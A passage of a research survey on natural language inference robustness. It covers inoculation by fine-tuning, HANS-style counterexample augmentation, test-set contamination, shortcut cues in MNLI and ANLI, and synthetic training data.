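Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed an experiment that works on natural language. The name compares the challenge examples to a small dose of a pathogen. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a model on the original dataset and test it on both the original and the challenge set. The difference between the scores is the performance gap.
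2. Continue training on a few challenge examples, between 5 and 1,000 in their experiments. Stop when accuracy on the original development data has not improved for five passes.
3. Test the model again on held-out examples from both sets.

If the gap closes and the original score holds, Liu and colleagues conclude that the original training data lacked variety. If neither score changes, they conclude that the model has a more basic weakness. If the original score falls, the challenge examples must conflict with the original data, for example because the labels have different proportions or one dataset has artifacts that the other lacks.

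They applied this to five of the six stress tests by Naik and colleagues, using ESIM and Decomposable Attention trained on MNLI.

| Stress test | Performance gap | MNLI accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | ESIM closed over 90% of it with 100 examples | Held | Gap in MNLI |
| Negation | ESIM closed over 90% of it with 100 examples | Held | Gap in MNLI |
| Spelling | Barely changed | Held | Weakness of the models |
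| Length mismatch | Barely changed | Held | Weakness of the models |
| Numbers | Closed completely, with 100 examples for ESIM and 750 for Decomposable Attention | Fell substantially | Conflict between the datasets |

One hundred examples are less than 0.03% of MNLI's training data. Liu and colleagues also tried several learning rates and reported the one that gave the best challenge score. Each model therefore had a good chance to adapt, which makes the failures to improve more convincing. On the spelling test, even a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter improved no more than the ordinary version.

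The length mismatch result matters less than "weakness" suggests, because ESIM's gap there was only 2.5 points to begin with. A finding about one design is also weak evidence about the next, since BERT and its successors lost hardly any accuracy on this test.

### Three rules that solve most of the number test

It seems unlikely that ESIM learned arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't have to. Three rules label most of the numerical test correctly without looking at a single number. Their appendix lists the rules with premise and hypothesis exchanged. In the order of Naik and colleagues' recipe, they are:

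| Where "more than" or "less than" occurs | Answer | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the premise | Neutral | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Only in the hypothesis | Entailment | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| In neither sentence | Contradiction | 1,235 | 1,235 |

That makes 6,233 correct answers out of 7,596, or 82%. The rules work because the recipe adds a comparison to every entailed hypothesis and makes neutral pairs by swapping the sentences, which moves the comparison into the premise. About half of the contradictions have no comparison.

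The rules may also explain why accuracy on MNLI fell. Most MNLI pairs contain neither phrase, so a model that learned to label pairs without them as contradictions would mislabel many entailed and neutral ones. The challenge set is at fault here, and the original low scores and the later high ones are equally poor evidence about a model's arithmetic. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that if models quickly master a set but get worse at the original task, the set probably covers only a narrow part of the phenomenon it tests.

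Inoculation is uninformative when one label dominates the challenge set. The antonym test consists entirely of contradictions, so fine-tuning on a few examples would teach a model to answer "contradiction" every time, whether or not it could recognize antonyms. Breaking NLI would cause nearly the same problem because most of its examples are contradictions.

### Learning one phrase

A closed gap on the negation test is also ambiguous, because every example in that test ends in the same words. Naik and colleagues had already tried retraining with many more such examples. They copied every MNLI training pair, added "and false is not true" to each copy's hypothesis, and retrained two models on the originals and copies together. Then they tested the models on a new tautology, "green is not red". The table gives accuracy in percent on the matched data.

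| Model | MNLI | "False is not true" | "Green is not red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, before | 70.2 | 51.4 | – |
| BiLSTM, after | 70.2 | 68.9 | 49.0 |
| Nie and Bansal's encoder, before | 74.2 | 39.5 | – |
| Nie and Bansal's encoder, after | 66.6 | 49.3 | 49.9 |

The BiLSTM learned to ignore one tautology almost perfectly, but this doesn't seem to have helped it with another, "green is not red". It scored 49.0% on the new phrase, close to its score on the old one before retraining. Naik and colleagues don't give its earlier score on the new phrase, so retraining may have helped slightly. They describe Nie and Bansal's encoder as getting worse on every test, but its score on the trained phrase rose by about ten points, while its MNLI score fell by almost eight.

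Liu and colleagues did not test a second tautology, so their repairs may have been just as narrow. They also inoculated reading-comprehension models against distracting sentences. One model closed more than 60% of its gap after 400 examples and lost 7% on the original test. Here too, the distractor always came last in the passage, so a model could improve just by ignoring the final sentence.

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) responded to this problem by making the test examples differ from the added training examples in a controlled way. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and then tested it on inferences involving dative alternation, as in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", and on number comparisons using "more than" and "less than".

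On the dative pairs, BERT initially got almost every entailment right but only 2% of the contradictions, which repeat the premise with the object deleted. With up to 4,000 added examples, it got 90% of the contradictions right, and its MNLI score fell by about two points. On numbers, it needed about 10,000 examples, and its MNLI score fell by up to 6.5 points. The challenge scores alone would point to gaps in MNLI in both cases.

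The controlled tests gave a different result for numbers. Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on comparisons between numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on the same sentence templates with numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299. Its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples and had apparently stopped improving. On dative pairs, BERT handled new verbs about as well as familiar ones, but when trained on simple sentences, it did less well on complex ones.

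Rozen and colleagues conclude that BERT has an inherent weakness with numbers and mostly memorizes specific pairs. The experiment doesn't fully support the first conclusion, because twenty consecutive numbers are very narrow training data, and by Geiger and colleagues' standard the data could still be to blame. Memorization is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the examples used numbers from 2 to 999, BERT became nearly perfect after training on 100,000 examples. Those numbers form about a million ordered pairs, so if the numbers were spread evenly, BERT had seen at most about a tenth of the pairs. BERT may instead learn roughly where each number falls in the range from several comparisons that include it, which would not help with numbers outside the range.

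### Whether the ability was already there

*What Does My QA Model Know?* (2019) treats fast learning as evidence that a model already had an ability, if the model's score on its original task also changes little. It inoculates science question-answering models with at most 3,000 examples for each new test and measures the "inoculation cost", the difference between a model's scores on its original task before and after inoculation.

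Quick improvement after training on examples is stronger evidence that a model already had an ability if the examples could not have taught it. A few thousand questions can show a model the format of a test, but they can't supply thousands of facts that appear only in the held-out questions, so a model that then answers those questions probably already knew the facts. But a hundred sentences ending in "and false is not true" contain everything a model needs to learn to ignore those words. Quick improvement on that test therefore doesn't show whether a model could already disregard tautologies, and Naik and colleagues' result suggests that theirs could not.

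*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a later study of inference from tables, found the same conflict that Liu and colleagues saw with numbers. Fine-tuning on counterfactual examples raised accuracy on new counterfactuals but lowered it on the original tests. If the models had learned the reasoning that both kinds of example require, accuracy on the original tests should not have fallen.

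### Low scores from older models

Even a well-founded low score applies only to the models that got it. Samuel Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, complained in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that researchers often cite old failures as if they were limits of current systems. He looked at a random sample of ten analysis papers on pre-trained models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT.

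The delay can matter a great deal. BERT did slightly worse than chance on a SuperGLUE test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, while DeBERTa, a similar model available by 2021, scored 96%. Bowman objects to papers that leave out which model failed, because readers then compare the successes of new systems with the weaknesses of old ones. He doesn't object to studying older models, since careful analysis takes time.

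### Test examples in the training data

A high score may be misleading if the model was trained on the test set. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, and researchers often publish test sets on the web. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) notes that C4, a collection used to train several models, contained several benchmarks' test data, which a crawler had copied from GitHub. It adds that the developers of the best models keep their training text secret, so outsiders can't check it directly.

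Where training text is public, its overlap with test sets varies greatly. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that C4 contains from 2% to more than 50% of the test inputs, depending on the GLUE task. According to the paper, copies that include the answers make a test unsuitable, and copies of the inputs alone may still give a misleading impression of how a model handles unfamiliar examples. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four text collections for 82 datasets and did not find most of them, but it did find some GLUE and SuperGLUE examples.

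Overlap between test examples and training text doesn't necessarily raise scores. Madaan and colleagues looked for sequences of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that occur in both. They found many in MNLI and SNLI, but leaving out the affected examples barely changed the scores. The matches probably come from the premises, which come from public sources in both datasets. This evidence covers only their own two models and can't rule out paraphrased copies.

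Developers also train on challenge data deliberately. Sileo (2023), in *tasksource*, put hundreds of English datasets into a common format and trained one model on all of them. They include the monotonicity test MED and the training set HELP, both by Yanaka and colleagues. When a dataset had no separate training and test sets, he put 80% of it into training. This may well make a better model, but MED can no longer show how that model handles monotonicity without training on similar examples.

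### Passing by another cue

A model that has never seen a test can still pass it in a way the test's designers didn't consider. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) examines one such way, in which a model relies on whether the hypothesis is attested, meaning supported by its training text, regardless of the premise. The researchers had language models judge each hypothesis on its own, then replaced the premises of entailed pairs with random ones. "Entailment" was now never the correct answer, but the models still gave it, more often for hypotheses they had judged to be attested.

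When items keep their original premises, a model can answer correctly by judging the hypothesis from what it already knows instead of from the premise. This habit could raise its score on the knowledge category of the GLUE diagnostic set, where a model may already know that there are good hikes in Japan. It would help little on HANS, because a model can't have learned from any text whether an unnamed senator danced.

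### Removing words from MNLI and ANLI

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) tests two explanations for high scores. Earlier studies showed that fine-tuned models keep much of their MNLI accuracy when a program deletes all the nouns, so that "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a". A language model that also keeps much of its accuracy might recognize the damaged example from its training text, or it might be using cues in the remaining words.

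The researchers tested eight language models and several fine-tuned ones on MNLI and on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose examples people wrote to fool strong models. To compare systems with different starting scores, they calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that each one kept:

*R* = 100 × (*s*ₚ − *c*) / (*s* − *c*)

Here *s* is accuracy on the intact text, *s*ₚ is accuracy on the altered text, and *c* is chance. The fine-tuned RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 72.8% on MNLI, where chance is 33.3%. The model kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, so *R* is 72%.

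Damaged text also made the language models favor a single answer. With nouns removed from the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs. Where a model's answer scores were available, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score. The correction raised DeepSeek's *R* from 22% to 49%.

| System | MNLI accuracy, intact (%) | Kept without nouns (%) | ANLI accuracy, intact (%) | Kept without nouns (%) |
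|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |

Every system kept more on MNLI. Model size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, had the smallest gap. Its figures are less certain because they come from 400 examples per task without the correction.

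Memorization doesn't explain this pattern well. The researchers searched the public training text of an earlier OLMo model and found the premises of more than 70% of pairs in the first two rounds of ANLI, compared with 21% for MNLI. Models therefore lost more on the benchmark with more familiar text. Within each benchmark, models lost no less on pairs with a familiar premise than on the rest. Seven of 80 such comparisons showed a reliable difference, and these went in both directions.

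Shortcuts explain more of the accuracy that remains when words are removed. The researchers trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone, and it labeled 54.3% of MNLI pairs correctly. When they removed the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 fewer points on the pairs this classifier had labeled correctly than on the others. When they removed the premise, the difference was 18.1 points. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern, but most of the other language models did not, and GPT-4o showed the reverse when the nouns were removed.

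### New examples that no model had seen

For a more direct test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built a set of 368 new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two language models outside the study wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid its known cues. Fourteen volunteers labeled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those where people agreed with the intended label. The final set has 168 pairs in MNLI's style, 148 without the cues, and 52 that match old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences.

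| Result for the language models | MNLI style (%) | Without the cues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact text | 98–100 | 93–98 |
| Kept without nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the other pairs. The models could not have memorized these MNLI-style pairs, so the effect doesn't require memorization. When only nouns and verbs remained, the advantage reversed in all seven models tested. The researchers attribute this to the loss of words such as "not", which are among MNLI's strongest cues.

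The reversal is weaker evidence than the result without nouns. Deleting "not" changes what a sentence means, so even a model that understood negation perfectly would do worse without it. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones.

Hypothesis cues don't fully explain the difference between MNLI and ANLI either. With no premise, GPT-4o kept 37% of its above-chance accuracy on ANLI but only 26% on MNLI, and DeepSeek and Muse Glimmer also kept more on ANLI. One possible reason is that many ANLI pairs come from Wikipedia, so a model may already know whether the hypothesis is true. The researchers found a similar pattern with yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark. Without seeing the evidence, five models kept between 64% and 89% of their ability to rank "yes" cases above "no" cases, most likely because they already knew the answers.

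The evidence that models use shortcuts rather than memorized answers is therefore strong for the new pairs but more tentative for MNLI itself, especially for commercial models whose training text is secret. The new set is also small, most of its pairs had one annotator, none of the annotators was a native English speaker, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. But the models' 93% to 98% accuracy on intact cue-free pairs suggests that they can make these inferences without the usual cues. A model can have the ability a benchmark is meant to measure and still use a shortcut for many of its answers on that benchmark.

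## Adding counterexamples to the training data

Researchers have also added counterexamples to the training data to repair a model, as well as to find out why it failed. As with inoculation, the model may learn only one sentence pattern, so the most informative tests use constructions that the added examples don't contain.

### Training on HANS-like examples

McCoy and colleagues used the HANS templates to generate 30,000 pairs that do not appear in HANS. They added these to MNLI's training data, making it about 8% larger, and retrained their four models. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the HANS columns show results after retraining.

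| Model | MNLI before | MNLI after | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72.4 | 66.0 | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| ESIM | 77.3 | 77.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SPINN | 67.0 | 63.9 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| BERT | 84.1 | 84.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

BERT also scored 100% on the entailed pairs, and no model scored below 92% on any group of them. Only Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, still did badly on the non-entailed pairs. It could handle the constituent pairs, though, because their labels mostly depend on single words such as "because" and "unless".

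A perfect score after this kind of training is not very impressive, because HANS is easy to learn. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa directly on HANS examples, and all models quickly reached 100%. They did the same with PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share their words but often differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" With the same number of training examples (11,990), the models had difficulty reaching 90%. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and people checked each one, whereas HANS sentences were generated from a few templates.

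### Testing on withheld templates

McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorized the templates. In each of five more experiments, they left six of the thirty templates out of the added data and tested the retrained model on those six.

BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs averaged 56% across all the withheld templates, up from 12% before any training on HANS-like examples. Its accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98% to 73%. Overall accuracy on the withheld templates therefore rose only from about 55% to 64%, compared with 100% when BERT had trained on every template.

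The averages conceal large differences. For six constructions, the researchers withheld the entailment template and the non-entailment template in the same experiment. These are BERT's accuracies in percent:

| Withheld construction | Entailed, before | Entailed, after | Non-entailed, before | Non-entailed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, with words rearranged | 100 | 100 | 25 | 97 |
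| Relative clauses, with words rearranged | 99 | 100 | 18 | 84 |
| Adverbs ("certainly", "probably") | 100 | 96 | 8 | 84 |
| Clause after a verb ("remembered that", "said that") | 99 | 43 | 22 | 98 |
| Clause after "because" or "unless" | 100 | 3 | 50 | 100 |
| Main clause next to "although" or "unless" | 100 | 97 | 0 | 17 |

The first three rows are good evidence of transfer. BERT learned to reject the false hypotheses and still accepted almost all the true ones, although the added data contained neither template. McCoy and colleagues suggest that in the adverb case, the other templates taught BERT not to accept every clause it found in the premise and to look at the particular adverb instead.

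The 100% for "unless" clauses is misleading, however, because BERT rejected nearly every hypothesis in that construction. It even rejected "The banker ran" given the premise "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", even though the hypothesis follows from it. Before the extra training, BERT was better at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

BERT failed completely on passives. McCoy and colleagues withheld each of the two passive templates in a separate experiment, so BERT always trained on the other. When its training included only true passive pairs, it accepted every false one, as it had before. When its training included only false passive pairs, it rejected every true one, although it had previously accepted them all. The researchers think it probably learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment", without learning who did what to whom.

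### Comparisons

McCoy and colleagues also tested the fully retrained BERT on the comparisons by Dasgupta and colleagues, a construction that HANS doesn't include. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues say this is probably because most HANS sentences are short.

The gain on short sentences shows that BERT learned something beyond the templates. But a rule for comparing two nouns should not depend much on how many adjectives surround them, so what BERT learned still depended on how closely a sentence resembled those in HANS. Its accuracy on the entailed comparisons stayed at 100%, but that means little because the entailed hypothesis repeats the premise.

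### Two explanations for BERT's failure

The HANS-like training used 1,000 examples of each template, and McCoy and colleagues left open how many a model needs. The answer could help explain why BERT failed in the first place. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, compare two explanations:

- **The Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis.** Pre-training did not give BERT some of the syntactic information it needs. It would have to learn from scratch how each construction affects inference, so it should need many examples of each, and training on one construction should do little for the others.
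- **The Missed Connection Hypothesis.** BERT already extracts the syntactic information, but MNLI has too few examples showing that this information matters for inference. A small number of examples of one construction should then be enough to make BERT use what it knows, and it should improve on other constructions too.

Both could be true, each for different parts of syntax. To test them, Min and colleagues made small sets of examples from MNLI's own sentences, which differ from HANS in vocabulary and style. They proceeded as follows:

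1. They searched the parse trees supplied with MNLI for sentences with a subject, a verb and one object. They skipped telephone conversations, which were noisier, and sentences where the subject or object was a pronoun or the verb was "be" or "have".
2. They either swapped the subject and object or put the sentence into the passive. They kept the tense and corrected the verb's agreement, so "the movie stars Matt Dillon and Gary Sinise" became "Matt Dillon and Gary Sinise star the movie".
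3. They paired the new sentence either with the original MNLI premise or with the sentence they had just transformed.
4. They labeled the pair by rule. Swapping the subject and object changes the meaning, so they assumed that the new sentence does not follow. Putting a sentence into the passive keeps its meaning, so the label stays the same.
5. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT on the combined data. The middle size is about 0.1% of MNLI's training data.

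One MNLI pair concerns paintings by El Greco. The premise is "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection", and the entailed hypothesis is "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos". It yields these new pairs:

| Method | New premise | New hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, original premise | The MNLI premise | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection | Non-entailment |
| Swap, source sentence as premise | The MNLI hypothesis | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection | Non-entailment |
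| Passive, original premise | The MNLI premise | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection | Entailment |
| Passive, source sentence as premise | The MNLI hypothesis | 16 El Grecos are contained by the small collection | Entailment |
| Passive and swap, source sentence as premise | The MNLI hypothesis | This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos | Non-entailment |

With the original premise, the researchers could use the swap only on entailed pairs. If a premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, no rule can determine whether the same is true of the swapped version. This method yielded at most 1,215 examples, so the largest sets were that size. Using the source sentence as the premise avoids this problem and works with any suitable sentence, so it doesn't require an inference dataset.

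Min and colleagues didn't check that the swapped sentences made sense. One swap turned "The carriage made a lot of noise" into "A lot of noise made the carriage". Some labels are also doubtful. The rule labels "The buyer met the seller" as not entailing "The seller met the buyer", although if the first is true, the second very likely is too.

They also included a control in which they shuffled the words of both sentences and assigned a random label. If this control worked as well as the swaps, BERT might only need to learn that its inferences are unreliable when it ignores word order.

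### Swaps worked better than passives

The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS. Without added examples, BERT averaged 28% over 100 training runs, compared with 16% in the single run that McCoy and colleagues reported. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 84% for every method and size.

| Added examples | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps, original premise | 7 | 40 | 44 |
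| Swaps, source sentence as premise | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Passives, original premise | 23 | 35 | 54 |
| Passives, source sentence as premise | 41 | 43 | 31 |
| Both kinds, original premise | 42 | 25 | 36 |
| Both kinds, source sentence as premise | 32 | 64 | 71 |
| Shuffled words, random label | 26 | 19 | 35 |

Most rows are averages of only five runs, which probably explains why the scores in several of them go up and down as the sets grow. Min and colleagues ran the most successful method, swaps with the source sentence as premise, 15 times for each size. Examples with shuffled words did not reliably improve the scores, so BERT needed examples in which word order determined the label.

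The El Greco pairs suggest why the choice of premise mattered. The original premise lacks the word "contain", so the first swapped pair is not a counterexample to the overlap heuristic. When the source sentence is the premise, both sentences have the same words except for the verb's ending, so a model that relies on shared words will get the pair wrong.

Passives may have helped less because they contain visible markers such as "by". Min and colleagues suggest that BERT could learn to use word order only in sentences with such a marker.

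### What BERT learned from the swaps

On the subject–object swaps in HANS, BERT's accuracy rose from 19% to 53% with 101 added training examples and to 100% with 405. The added pairs use a different vocabulary, so BERT had not just memorized words. It also improved on constructions that none of the added examples were meant to teach. Its accuracy on false hypotheses built from relative clauses, such as "The banker called the tourists" for the premise "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", rose from 33% to 83%.

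But BERT also rejected more true hypotheses. With the largest set of swaps, its accuracy fell from 96% to 77% on the entailed overlap pairs and from 99% to 85% on the entailed subsequence pairs. Its overall accuracy on HANS rose only from 57% to 62%. The MNLI score doesn't reflect these drops because MNLI has so few pairs with complete overlap.

BERT might merely have become less willing to answer "entailment" when two sentences share all their words. We can check this for the four overlap constructions that have both a true and a false template. The table shows BERT's accuracy, in percent, before and after training with 1,215 swaps. We calculated the averages from the accuracies that Min and colleagues report.

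| Construction | True accepted, before | True accepted, after | False rejected, before | False rejected, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clauses | 99 | 89 | 33 | 83 | 66.0 | 86.0 |
| Prepositional phrases | 100 | 86 | 41 | 89 | 70.5 | 87.5 |
| Conjunctions | 83 | 66 | 45 | 81 | 64.0 | 73.5 |
| Passives | 100 | 67 | 1 | 13 | 50.5 | 40.0 |

The averages for the first two constructions rose by 17 to 20 points, to well above 50%. They would have stayed near 50% if BERT couldn't tell true from false hypotheses and had only become less likely to predict entailment. The constituent pairs are also evidence against a general drop in entailment predictions, since BERT still predicted entailment for 97% of the true hypotheses, compared with 99% before.

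Part of the gains could still come from BERT becoming less likely to answer "entailment" overall. If it was already slightly less confident about the false hypotheses than the true ones, a higher threshold for answering "entailment" would lead it to reject more of the false ones. But this explanation assumes that BERT could already partly tell them apart before it was trained on any swaps, which is the claim of the Missed Connection Hypothesis.

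Passives are the exception. After training, BERT accepted 67% of the true passive hypotheses and 87% of the false ones, which is worse than guessing. In a true pair, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", the two nouns switch sides of the verb, as they do in the added swaps, whereas the nouns in a false pair stay in place.

This suggests that BERT may have learned a cruder rule than real syntax, such as rejecting a hypothesis if a noun has moved from one side of the verb to the other. The rule would also give the right answer for the other three constructions. In the banker example, "banker" comes after "called" in the premise but before it in the false hypothesis. The rule would also explain why BERT improved so little on subsequences and constituents, where the words stay in order. Its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose only from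 5% to 23% for subsequences and from 13% to 18% for constituents.

The rule can't fully explain the results, however. BERT still accepted most true passives, and it improved on one kind of subsequence where no noun changes sides. In pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", its rate of rejecting the second sentence rose from 2% to 50%. A fair test of the rule would need new pairs, in constructions other than the passive, where nouns change sides but keep their roles.

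### Weighing the two explanations

The results on swaps, relative clauses and prepositional phrases favor the Missed Connection Hypothesis. A few hundred examples could hardly teach BERT English grammar from scratch, and they improved its accuracy on constructions they did not contain. The crude rule about nouns and verbs weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it. To apply that rule, BERT would still need to identify the relevant nouns and verb in long sentences, and MNLI alone had not taught it to use that information.

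Min and colleagues think the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis may hold for passives. BERT's accuracy on false passive hypotheses was 13% after training on 1,215 swaps and only 1% after training on 1,215 passives. But when McCoy and colleagues added 1,000 examples of each passive template, BERT classified all the passive test examples correctly. BERT could therefore learn the construction, but it apparently needed direct examples of both true and false hypotheses.

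The 1% is weaker evidence than it seems. The added passives have an active premise and a passive hypothesis, whereas the HANS examples have a passive premise and an active hypothesis. BERT might have learned the relation in only one direction, as models seem to do with pairs of antonyms. Or it may have had the information, but the examples may not have made clear enough how to use it.

Tu and colleagues found 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI's training data whose hypotheses use only words from the premise. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, probably with stricter criteria.) Tu's group sorted all the non-entailed pairs by word overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with those that overlapped most. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. By the time they had removed 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models did little better than chance. Removing the same number of random examples had no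 such effect.

Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-training helps models learn from rare counterexamples but doesn't let them extrapolate to patterns they have never seen. This fits the Missed Connection Hypothesis, since the same pre-trained models did better or worse depending on how much evidence the inference data contained. The researchers had to remove far more than 727 pairs to bring accuracy close to chance, which suggests that the models also learned from pairs with heavy but incomplete overlap.

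The two explanations may be ends of a scale. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarizes a 2021 study by Charles Lovering and colleagues, which found that two things predict how much a feature influences a model's decisions: how easily the model can extract the feature after pre-training, and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contains. On this view, passives may need more examples because their structure is harder for BERT to extract, even if it is not missing entirely.

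### When a model replaces one shortcut with another

Training a model not to rely on a shortcut doesn't ensure that it learns the correct rule. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) studies this problem using an artificial task whose shortcut and correct rule are both known.

They trained 1,191 small recurrent networks to sort sequences of ten numbers into two classes. In one version, a sequence belongs to class 1 if it contains the same number twice in a row. In the original training data, every sequence of class 1 also contained the number 2, and no other sequence did, so a network could get perfect results by looking for a 2. The researchers then added two kinds of counterexample in varying amounts:

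- Sequences with a 2 but no repeated neighbors, which belong to class 0. These correspond to non-entailed pairs with complete word overlap, which a template can produce in any quantity.
- Sequences with repeated neighbors but no 2, which belong to class 1. These correspond to entailed pairs without much overlap, which usually require human writers.

Adding the first kind made the networks better at that kind but had no measurable effect on the second. When the correct rule was hard to detect, as with repeated neighbors, the networks could stop relying on the 2 without properly learning the rule. When counterexamples made up no more than roughly 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on some kinds of sequence but stayed level or fell on others. Jha and colleagues interpret this as the networks switching from one surface rule to another. They warn that testing a model only on the phenomenon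 the added examples target probably overstates the benefit.

The swaps by Min and colleagues are counterexamples of the first kind and make up well under 1% of the training data, so the warning applies to them. We would expect the lower accuracy on entailed pairs and the reversal on passives if BERT had partly replaced one surface rule with another. But the comparison is limited because the networks had no pre-training, and so had no knowledge of the correct rule to draw on. MNLI also already contains many examples of the second kind, because the vast majority of its entailed hypotheses include at least one word not in the premise. This may be why BERT's MNLI score did not fall.

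### Training data written by language models

The problem persists in larger models. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI, and the models rejected only 39% and 45% of the false HANS hypotheses, respectively. Developers also increasingly train models on text written by other models. If those models rely on a shortcut, the examples they write might follow it even more closely than human-written ones do.

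In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They fine-tuned one copy on MNLI to write new sentence pairs for a given label, and it produced 1.8 million. They trained other copies as classifiers on between zero and 391,722 MNLI pairs, then trained each one further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 of the generated pairs. For comparison, they also trained classifiers further on the same amounts of ordinary MNLI data. They expected the generated pairs to raise accuracy on MNLI and lower it on HANS.

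Accuracy on HANS clearly fell further with more generated data only for the classifier that had started with 20,000 MNLI pairs. The one that had started with all of MNLI also lost accuracy, but the loss didn't grow steadily with the amount of generated data. In most settings, ordinary MNLI data raised HANS accuracy more than generated data did, or lowered it less, so the generated pairs were somewhat worse than ordinary ones but not as harmful as the researchers had feared. On MNLI itself, enough generated data helped the less trained classifiers about as much as ordinary data did.

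Zhang and Pavlick also checked whether biased data could do harm in this setup. They selected generated pairs so that all the entailed hypotheses, and none of the others, used only words from the premise. Training on these pairs drove accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS toward zero. The classifiers were therefore not immune to bad data, so immunity can't explain the weaker effect of the unselected pairs.

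Their counts of complete overlap help explain the result:

| Label | MNLI pairs with complete overlap (%) | Generated pairs with complete overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.64 | 3.85 |
| Neutral | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Contradiction | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Complete overlap was about twice as common in the generated data for all three labels. Of the pairs with complete overlap, 90% are entailments in MNLI and 92% in the generated data. The shortcut was only slightly more reliable in the generated data, which also contained about twice as many counterexamples to it for its size. The result might differ for a generator that exaggerated the link between overlap and entailment more, or for models trained over several rounds on their own output, which Zhang and Pavlick did not test.

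They also did not filter the generated pairs for quality or bias. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) had used language models to write new versions of SNLI and MNLI and then filtered them. They measured how much stronger the link between each simple feature and a label was than chance would produce, and removed examples that contributed to strong links. This approach replaces the training set instead of adding counterexamples to it, so it doesn't require a template for each shortcut. Models trained on the filtered data generalized better than those trained on the original datasets in every setting that Wu and colleagues tested.

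## Using HANS to compare training runs and training methods

Min and colleagues compared their augmented models with the average of 100 ordinary BERTs because a single BERT's score on HANS depends heavily on chance. To show that a method improves on ordinary training, researchers need a gain larger than this chance variation.

### One hundred runs of the same training

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pre-trained model and went through the same examples three times. The runs differed only in the random order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

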